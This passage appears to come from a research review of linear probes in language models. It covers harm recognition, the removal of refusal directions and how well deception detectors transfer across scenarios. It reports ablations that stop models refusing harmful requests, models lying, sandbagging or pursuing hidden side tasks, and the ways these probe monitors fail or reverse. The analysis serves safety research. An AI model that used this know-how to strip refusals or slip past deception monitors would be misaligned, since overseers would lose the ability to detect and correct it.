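If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for the safe statement and 0.1 for the harmful one, and "No" the reverse, the index is 0.18. If it gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.1 for both statements, the index is 0.82, because "Yes" is the more probable answer to two contradictory statements.

Some pairs differ only by the word "not", as in a claim that a group of people is inferior and its negation. As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" in these pairs with the meaningless string "ttt", which keeps an extra word in the same position but doesn't reverse the sentence's meaning.

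The placeholder lowered scores only for models that had distinguished harmful from safe statements, so the probes for those models were not just detecting an additional word. Ramjee's experiment cannot rule out that explanation for [T] because it had no comparable neutral token.

The control leaves two other explanations open. The probe may be detecting negation, since a negation detector would also fail once "not" disappears. To rule this out, researchers would have to cross harm with negation, as Shi crossed framing with verdict, by including an equal number of pairs in which "not" makes a safe statement harmful. The probe may also be detecting truth, since a claim that some group is inferior is false as well as harmful, and contrast-consistent search was designed to find what a model treats as true. To separate truth from harm, researchers would need harmful statements that are true and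 harmless ones that are false.

The method alone also cannot distinguish agreement from disagreement. When p⁺ and p⁻ sum to 1, replacing each with its complement leaves the loss unchanged. Researchers need labels to decide which end of the scale means "yes", so a probe that appears to show a model believing harmful statements may only have the wrong sign.

### Harmful requests

Developers worry more about requests for help with a crime than about sentences describing one. *SKIN-DEEP* (Lee et al.) compared the activations of harmful and benign requests in 21 instruction-tuned models, using different subsets for different tests. In the four models studied most closely, the two kinds of request were 2.71 to 3.23 standard deviations apart on prompts not used to fit the direction. Among all 14 models tested this way, the smallest gap was 1.69, in Qwen-2.5-3B.

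These gaps are several times larger than those on the Reddit posts, but the two sets of requests are also easier to tell apart. The 500 harmful requests came from three collections of prompts for safety testing, and the 500 benign ones came from two collections of everyday instructions. Lee and colleagues matched them only by length, so the sets differ in subject and typical phrasing. A model that only detected whether a prompt resembled a safety test would separate them too. Pairs of requests with the same subject and sentence form, such as how to get into one's own locked car and how to get into a stranger's, would be more convincing.

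The separation recurs across model families only in a limited sense. The four main models arrange the prompts similarly, as measured by CKA, but they could agree this much just by grouping the prompts by topic. Computing CKA separately within the harmful requests and within the benign ones would show whether the models agree on anything finer.

The layer where the separation is greatest differs between models. In four 32-layer models built on Mistral-7B, the largest gap was at layer 1 in one model and at layers 13, 19 and 22 in the others. Shi's directions were clearest between 34% and 47% of the way through the network, and Yu and colleagues found that moral features peak in the middle of Llama models but towards the ends of Qwen models. A monitor that works at one layer of one model therefore has to be set up again for each new model.

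### Removing directions to weaken refusal

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing a single direction could stop a model from refusing harmful requests. This refusal direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Lee and colleagues tested it against the first principal component of the activations and the first component from contrastive PCA, which compares the model with its base version. They removed each direction at one layer while the model responded to 100 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests the model refused.

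| Model | Nothing removed | First principal component | Contrastive component | Refusal direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 2 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86 | 84 | 86 | 68 | 86 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96 | 93 | 96 | 92 | 96 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 31 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 28 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 22 | 17 | 11 | 6 | 21 |

In four of the six models, removing at least one of the directions weakened refusal by the paper's criterion, which requires that the confidence intervals before and after removal do not overlap. The most effective direction was the first principal component in Llama and the refusal direction in Qwen and SOLAR. In Mistral-7B-v0.2, all three directions had a clear effect. Removing random directions changed little, so the effects do not come from disturbing the activations in general. In Llama, removing the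 fourth principal component raised refusal from 14% to 32%.

The gaps of 2.71 to 3.23 standard deviations between harmful and benign requests were measured along directions of the same kind as the contrastive component. Removing this component left refusal almost unchanged in all four of the main models, so those models apparently did not need it in order to refuse.

The first column of the table supports the same conclusion. Mistral-7B-v0.3 refused 4% of the harmful requests and Gemma-2-9B refused 96%, yet their gaps were nearly the same size, 2.71 and 2.88. In a second test with other prompts and a different judge, Mistral complied with 84% of harmful requests and Gemma with 2%. If the gap reflects recognition of harm at all, Mistral recognises harmful requests about as well as Gemma does but still complies with most of them.

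### A score for fragile refusal

Fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can make a model stop refusing, and Lee and colleagues propose a geometric score to predict how easily this happens. For a model with L layers,

GFS = Σ (ℓ/L) × |d_ℓ| × (1 − |cos(v_ℓ, r_ℓ)|)

where d_ℓ is the gap at layer ℓ, v_ℓ is the contrastive component and r_ℓ is the refusal direction. A high score means that harmful and benign requests are far apart, especially in late layers, along a direction other than the refusal direction.

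Five of the fine-tuned models had been safe before fine-tuning. Gemma had the lowest score of the five, 1.315, and after training on 200 harmless examples it complied with 68% of harmful requests on average, while the other four complied with all of them. This is weak evidence of a link between score and compliance, because if one model out of five stands out, it will have the lowest score one time in five by chance. Gemma also complied with every harmful request after training on 10, 25, 50, 100 or 150 examples, so it stood out at only one of the larger training sizes.

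Lee and colleagues measured the gap between harmful and benign requests only before fine-tuning. If the gap stayed the same size after fine-tuning had stopped the model from refusing, this would be strong evidence that the gap reflects the content of the requests and has little to do with the model's willingness to comply.

### Fifteen tokens are enough

Saglam and colleagues (2025) found that adding an instruction to reason, about 15 tokens long, also produces linearly separable clusters, so linear separation does not require a moral difference.

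This is a particular problem for studies of reasoning, because researchers often obtain good and bad reasoning by changing the prompt, for example by adding a threat, a description of a reckless speaker or a jailbreak. These additions are at least a few tokens long, and often far more than 15. Such studies need a third prompt that is equally long and distinctive but does not make the reasoning worse, which would serve the same purpose as the neutral trigger that Ramjee's experiment lacked.

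### From recognising wrongdoing to reasoning towards it

Recognising wrongdoing in a text or a request is different from reasoning towards it. Better recognition could make a model safer, because it has to notice a harmful request before it can refuse, but it could also make the model more effective at causing harm. A model with either good or bad intentions could therefore show the separations described in this section.

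A study connecting the two would have to start with reasoning the model writes itself. Researchers could give a model the same harmful request many times and sort the traces into those that work towards complying and those that work towards declining. Because the request is identical in both groups, recognising it cannot explain a difference between them. The study would also need cases in which the model reasons towards something wrong after a harmless request, such as planning to hide a fee when asked for a household budget. Together with ordinary answers to harmless requests, these cases would cross the content of the request with the aim of the reasoning, as Shi crossed framing with verdict.

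The researchers would then fit a direction on texts that the model only reads and apply it unchanged to the traces. If the direction reflects recognition alone, it should score complying and declining traces about equally for the same harmful request, and it should not separate the budget with the hidden fee from an honest budget. If it also reflects the aim of the reasoning, it should score complying traces higher than declining ones, and the budget with the hidden fee higher than an honest one.

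The researchers could test whether the model uses the direction by removing it only while the model reasons. Afterwards, in a new conversation, they would ask the unaltered model whether the request was harmful. They would also have to ask the altered model the same question. If the altered model abandoned its harmful plans but could still identify harmful requests, the direction would have a role beyond recognising harm. If it also lost the ability to identify harmful requests, the experiment would not show whether its aim had changed or it had just stopped understanding the request.

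## Whether a boundary learned in one scenario holds in another

Developers can collect examples of some kinds of misbehaviour but cannot foresee every kind, so a boundary is much more useful for monitoring if it also holds in scenarios it was not trained on. Ramjee tested whether probes trained on one combination of triggers worked on another, but only within the same set of stories. Researchers have tested transfer most often on deception, for which several public collections of labelled lies exist.

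Many of these tests build on a linear probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model read each factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ignored the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not learn from whether the finished statement was true. The probe detected deception in quite different scenarios, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation, with an AUROC above 0.96. But it also flagged some completely honest responses, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

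The labels in this training set recorded which instruction the model had received, not whether it had lied. Most later deception datasets also rely on instructions, which makes their results hard to interpret.

### Transfer matrices

To measure transfer systematically, researchers train a probe on each of several datasets and test every probe on all of them. The results form a transfer matrix, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. The diagonal shows how well each probe does on new examples from its own dataset, and the other cells show how well it does on the other datasets.

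Kumar used three datasets, each with 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive examples. In the first, a system prompt told the model to answer factual questions honestly or to give false answers. In the second, the model played characters who deceive. The third contained answers that contradicted the model's apparent beliefs. These are the AUROCs for Gemma 3 27B:

| Training set | Tested on instructed lying | Tested on role-play | Tested on belief contradiction |
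|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lying | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| Belief contradiction | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

The three smaller models, with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, show the same contrast. Probes for instructed lying reached at least 0.998 on their own dataset in every model, but only the role-play probe in the 4-billion-parameter model transferred well to both of the other datasets (0.874 and 0.854).

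An AUROC of 0.147 means that the direction still separates the two classes, but in reverse. A direction unrelated to belief contradiction would give about 0.5. By the formula that links AUROC to Cohen's d, the deceptive examples score about 1.5 standard deviations lower than the honest ones. Flipping the probe's sign would raise its AUROC to 0.853, but a monitoring team would need labelled examples from the new scenario to know that it had to do this. Until then, the probe would flag honest answers first.

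A superficial difference, such as tone, could produce such a reversal. Several of the lies that Kumar quotes are chatty, with phrases like "Absolutely!", while the honest answers to the same questions are plain. If the honest answers in another dataset were chattier than the lies, a probe that relied on tone would rank them as more deceptive.

Each probe came from the layer that worked best for its training set, so Kumar tested whether this choice of layer caused the failures. In the two largest models, Kumar retrained the probes at the layer that worked best for the test set. Average transfer fell by 0.048 at 12 billion parameters and 0.028 at 27 billion. The averages before retraining were 0.711 and 0.602, but the off-diagonal cells of the transfer matrices average 0.575 and 0.418, and Kumar does not explain the difference. Kumar also tried only one alternative layer for each test set,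 and Kumar's resampling showed that the best layer is close to arbitrary.

Kumar also concludes, from probes restricted to a few principal components, that no single direction represents deception. On instructed lying, the first component alone gave an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.80, while five components gave at least 0.908 in every model. However, a linear probe scores each activation by its position along a single direction, no matter how many components it uses. The probe on all 5,376 coordinates therefore separated the classes almost perfectly along one direction, though not the one along which the activations varied most. The failures in the transfer matrix are better evidence against a universal direction.

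Kumar ruled out the model's uncertainty about the next token as one possible explanation for what the probes detect. Probe scores correlated only weakly with this uncertainty, and removing its contribution lowered the AUROC by less than 0.004.

### The lie or the instruction to lie

When Kumar told the models to lie, 29% to 41% of their answers, depending on the model, still contained the correct answer. The probe detected these failed lies about as well as successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.998 for failed lies and 1.000 for successful ones in the 27-billion-parameter model, and 0.999 and 0.998 in the 4-billion-parameter model. If the probe were detecting false answers, it should have scored the failed lies like honest answers.

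The probe thus responds to something present whether or not the model lies. This could be an intention to deceive, which would still be valuable to detect, or a trace of the system prompt. Kumar considers the second explanation more likely but does not rule out the first.

A probe that only recognised the instruction could still look like a good lie detector. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how often the two labels agree when both instructions are equally common:

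agreement = ½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest and d_deceptive are the shares of answers that are lies under each instruction. By Kumar's count, the 27-billion-parameter model lied 61.6% of the time when told to. If it never lied when told to be honest, a detector that always identified the instruction correctly would be right about whether an answer was a lie 81% of the time. This count is rough because it only checks whether the expected answer appears in the text. One response counted as a lie because it said "World War II" instead of "WWII".

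The instructions also largely determine how well a probe transfers. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different pairs of instructions, sets of facts, layers and token positions. The pair of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and no other factor accounted for more than 3%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the pair accounted for 71.0%. The two classes in the training data contain the same statements and differ only in the instruction, so the instruction was bound to matter more than the facts. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes capture an intent to deceive rather than the content of the statements, but the result does not show whether the probes learned that intent or the wording that evoked it.

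### New topics

The easiest kind of transfer test changes only the topic. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B, each with 12 facts from one topic (geography, science or history). Each probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers in the other two topics.

Every lie in this experiment followed the same invitation to play a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that a probe could score perfectly by detecting the invitation, so perfect transfer across topics does not show that the probe detects deception. A probe trained on English lies also scored 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even after Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones. The padding rules out prompt length as the explanation, but the probe could still be detecting the request to make something up.

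True and false statements provide a better test because the model doesn't have to be told to lie. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) uses statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of these five kinds transferred well to the other four.

The "true" ethical statements describe acceptable conduct, such as giving a jury correct information. A probe trained on plain facts can evidently distinguish right from wrong conduct to a considerable degree. The model may represent falsehood and wrongdoing in partly the same way, or false and immoral statements may share a more general property, such as sounding wrong. Either way, a probe that separates moral from immoral text may not be specific to morality.

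Evidence is weaker that a boundary between a model's own correct and incorrect answers holds across scenarios. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) fitted directions for correct answers on three question sets in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Most pairs of directions from different sets were close to perpendicular, with cosines below 0.17. This does not directly contradict Ying and colleagues, because the question sets differ in format as well as topic, and a wrong answer need not be a lie.

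### New formats

Transfer is much less reliable when the form of deception changes. Natarajan and colleagues tested the original pair of instructions on ten datasets using Gemma 2 9B. The AUROC averaged 0.689. It was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, 0.518 on deliberate underperformance, and 0.374 on a set of lies told under pressure about facts the model knew. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained enough information to separate the classes.

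Natarajan and colleagues then wrote pairs of instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and dishonesty under pressure. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, raised the average to only 0.721. Choosing the best specific pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797, and the pair about pressure raised the lowest score from 0.374 to 0.697.

They recommend that organisations decide which deception worries them most and train a probe for it. The 0.797 figure is somewhat inflated because they picked the best of 23 pairs after seeing the test results. Even so, it is far below what probes trained on the test scenarios achieve. The recommendation also assumes that a developer knows what kind of deception to expect.

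Nyoma also changed the format, training probes on the fiction game and testing them on a bluffing game in which the model invented its own lie, and vice versa. Within a model family, the AUROC averaged 0.873. To move probes between families, Nyoma replaced each activation with its cosine similarities to the activations of 48 fixed prompts, which gives every model the same number of coordinates with comparable meanings. When both family and format changed, the AUROC averaged 0.821.

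Some of this success depended on prompt length. When Nyoma used meaningless padding to make honest and lying prompts equally long, without changing the format, the AUROC for transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly zero, while transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Nyoma suspects that Phi-3 reacts unusually strongly to the padding. An AUROC near zero again means an almost complete reversal, so the direction still separated the two groups of prompts, but not in a way that could be called detecting deception.

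### New styles

Kumar's style test kept the questions and the instruction to lie but also told the model to answer in a particular style, such as that of a pirate or a small child. The probes had been trained only on ordinary answers. Their AUROC averaged 0.652 for the Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, 0.759 at 4 billion and 0.609 at 12 billion, and fell to 0.485 for the largest model. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite the cues the probes had learned.

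Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, where the AUROC reached 0.979 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 in the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar concludes that the collapse was an artefact of narrow training data.

In the largest model, changing the layer improved performance more than varying the training data did. The original test used layer 27, where the probe averaged 0.485 on the four new styles. The repaired probe used layer 34, where even a probe trained only on ordinary answers averaged 0.921. Adding styles to the training data raised that average by 0.062, and Kumar attributes the rest of the difference between the two tests to the layer. Such a large shift also weakens the layer control for the transfer matrix, because that control used only one other layer per test set.

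The style-varied probe can still rely on the instruction, because every prompt in the style test told the model either to answer honestly or to give a false answer. The probe may have learned to recognise that instruction in any style.

### Why failed transfer does not rule out a shared direction

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and lying always adds 1 to the first. In scenario A, lies also happen to be wordier than honest answers, which adds 3 to the second number. In scenario B, lies happen to be terser, which subtracts 3 from it.

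The difference in means in A is (1, 3), so a probe built from A uses the direction (1, 3)/√10. In B, lying shifts the activation by (1, −3), and the score changes by

(1 × 1 + 3 × (−3)) / √10 = −8/√10 ≈ −2.5

The probe therefore ranks lies below honest answers in B. However, the direction (1, 0) separates lies from honest answers in both scenarios, with a d of 3.3 and an AUROC of 0.99 if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. A probe trained on A alone doesn't learn this direction because chattiness is the easier cue, but one trained on equal numbers of examples from A and B does, because the average of (1, 3) and (1, −3) is (1, 0).

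Ying and colleagues make this argument about real models. They added two kinds of lying that probes had trouble detecting. In the first, the model changed its answer to an exam question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements counted as lies because they broke the user's expectation. Probes trained on other domains scored about 0.55 on both.

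A probe trained on the second kind scored 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. The labels alone may explain this reversal. True statements counted as lies in the probe's training data, so anything it learned about literal truth would make it rank ordinary statements backwards.

A probe trained on all domains together performed about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist even where a probe trained on one domain fails on another. They propose that truthfulness has directions at every level of generality, from those that work in all domains to those that work in only one.

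As part of their evidence, they trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what was left, repeating this to extract directions one at a time. The first five directions were perpendicular to each other and each classified well across domains, which gives no reason to single out one of them as the truth direction. The accuracy of the first ranged from 0.85 on logic to 1.00 on insider trading. After removing these five and several partly shared directions, they could still find directions that worked in one domain and were near chance in the others.

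Success on all domains is also weaker evidence of a shared feature than it appears, because the training data included examples from every test domain. Suppose that lying increases only the first coordinate of the activation vector in scenario A and only the second in scenario B. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 detects lying in both, although the two kinds of lie share no feature. It would fail in a scenario where lying changed only the third coordinate. Researchers have to leave the test domain out of training to distinguish a shared feature from a sum of separate cues.

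*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested whether probes for the correctness of answers transfer between tasks. Probes trained on every task except the target performed much worse on the target, and the directions from the other tasks could not be combined into one that worked. However, Ying and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2024) in which training on more than 40 datasets gave reliable transfer to new tasks. Finding a shared direction may therefore depend on how varied the training data is.

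Comparing the angles between probes does not settle the matter either. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between two probe directions explained only 56% of the variation in transfer. They proposed a weighted version:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Weighting by Σ largely removes the effect of coordinates that barely vary, which matters because the 8,192-dimensional activations varied in fewer than 100 effective dimensions. The weighted version explained 98% of the variation in transfer.

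The close fit is not very surprising, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, with w_AᵀΣw_B as their covariance. The second probe separates the test classes almost perfectly, so a probe whose scores correlate with its scores must do well too. The measure therefore describes how well a probe transfers but doesn't explain why. Still, it shows that a small ordinary cosine, like those in *Correctness Is a Direction*, is a poor reason to rule out transfer.

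### Finding the part that transfers

If a probe fails because it relies on the wrong cues, discarding those cues should help. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. A probe trained on role-play scored 0.706 on false reports about insider trading, 0.874 on a related insider-trading set and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance.

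They then restricted the probe to a few of the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations. They added one component at a time, choosing whichever most improved performance on labelled examples from the target dataset. The probe's weights still came only from role-play. With 8 to 15 components, it reached 0.929 on insider-trading reports and 0.832 on underperformance, measured on target examples not used to select components.

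Role-play data thus contains a direction that works in the other scenarios, as the two-number example suggests. Selecting the components that the original probe weighted most heavily did no better than using the full activations, so those components were not the useful ones.

The procedure needs labelled examples of the deception it is meant to detect, so a developer cannot use it for unforeseen cases. As a substitute, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component from the examples that scored highest and lowest on it, then judge how general the contrast was. The 19 components it rated most general recovered 78% of the possible gain on insider-trading reports but only 25% on underperformance. These results come from one model and one training set. Each target also had its own selection of components, and only five components appeared in more than one selection.

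### When truth and the expected answer coincide

A probe can also fail because its training examples fit two meanings equally well. Jayabahu demonstrated this with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model has to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. The true bit and the expected answer are always the same in conversations with allies and always opposite in conversations with rivals, so a probe trained only on ally conversations may learn either one.

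Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for playing the game well, until it lied to rivals in every test. At the final layer, probes trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals, because they had learned to track the expected answer instead. The model still represented the truth when it lied, since probes trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations.

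Retraining a probe for each condition can mislead researchers. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals. Probes retrained for each variant scored between 0.080 and 1.000, as if some wordings reversed the model's representation of truth. A single fixed probe scored at least 0.875 on every variant. On the same examples from one variant, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986, although both were perfect on conversations with allies.

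The probes trained on both kinds of conversation had twice as many examples, including labelled lies, which a developer may not have. The probes may also have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a variant where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, probes for Gemma-2-9B performed at chance through layer 16 and perfectly in later layers, which suggests they detected more than a copied bit. But in that variant, no model that Jayabahu trained or instructed reliably deceived rivals.

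### From instructed to spontaneous deception

A model that actually deceives its users will usually do so without being instructed to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared deception with and without an instruction in Llama-3.1-70B. In the spontaneous case, the prompt described a situation with an incentive to deceive but did not ask for deception, and a judge model labelled the responses.

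| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

The last figure is the best that Luikham found across several choices of token position. Probes trained on instructed deception also failed to distinguish between forms of deception in spontaneous responses. They correctly classified 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions, and labelled nearly all honest responses as honest.

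Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also works on obvious cases. The design of the datasets suggests a simpler explanation. Each instructed example contains both a lie and an instruction to lie, so a probe that detects either will do well. A probe trained on these examples may rely on the instruction, which spontaneous examples lack. Consistent with this, a probe at the last token of the prompt scored only 0.604 on spontaneous deception.

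An AUROC of 0.918 is still much better than Kumar's results, and the two kinds of deception directions had cosines of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Luikham wrote both datasets in the same format, with a scenario, a stated fact and a question about it, whereas Kumar's datasets differed in many ways. Some failures that seem to come from differences between kinds of deception may therefore come from differences in format.

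Interventions showed the opposite asymmetry. Adding the direction for instructed fabrication to spontaneous prompts raised the judge's fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100, while the direction from spontaneous fabrication raised it only to 45.9. The best directions for steering came from the last token of the prompt, where probes could hardly detect spontaneous deception.

Ying and colleagues also found that a direction useful for detection may not be useful for control. In Llama-3.1-8B, most domain-specific directions slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers, by 0.05 in log-odds on average, while the general direction weakened it by 0.07. So even when a probe transfers from one scenario to another, the model may not use the same direction in both.

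### Larger models and more varied data

Kumar repeated the transfer test on four Gemma models of different sizes and concludes that kinds of deception become more distinct as models grow. When probes were tested on a kind of deception they weren't trained on, the average AUROC was 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42 from the smallest model to the largest, so only the largest model's result fits that conclusion. Most of its drop comes from reversals, where a probe scores below 0.5 because it ranks the examples backwards. Flipping the sign of those probes in every model gives averages of 0.63, 0.70, 0.64 and 0.67, with no clear trend.

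Further training can change how well probes transfer, even when model size stays the same. Ying and colleagues compared base models with versions trained for conversation. They tested probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction on agreement with mistaken users. The probes scored 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the conversational version. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

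In the largest models, the results depend heavily on the training data. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) studied Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and found that a mismatch between datasets could raise a linear probe's false alarms to impractical levels. A later project from the same organisation, FAR.AI, addressed this with much more varied data. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds and trained probes on models as large as Qwen3.5-397B.

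They tested these probes on agents doing long computer tasks, some of which had been told to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The best AUROC was 0.987, slightly above the 0.977 of the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The probes performed better with more training data. The instruction alone cannot explain the result, because steps taken before an agent began the side task counted as harmless, even though the instruction was already in its prompt.

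Another test in *Telling FIBS* keeps the probe from relying on differences in the text. Two fine-tuned models each denied having a particular hidden goal, and the denial was true for only one of them. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. A general difference between the two models could also have separated the scores, and with only two models, it would have done so in the right direction half the time. However, probes also distinguished the true hidden goal from other goals within a single model, with an AUROC of up to 0.997.

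These are the strongest transfer results so far, but they do not establish a linear boundary. The most flexible probe is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and many tokens, so it could apply different rules to different kinds of deception. The results also concern statements more than reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that only 5.5% of the training transcripts contain any reasoning. They define their target as statements the model believes to be false, which excludes harmful plans that a model describes truthfully.
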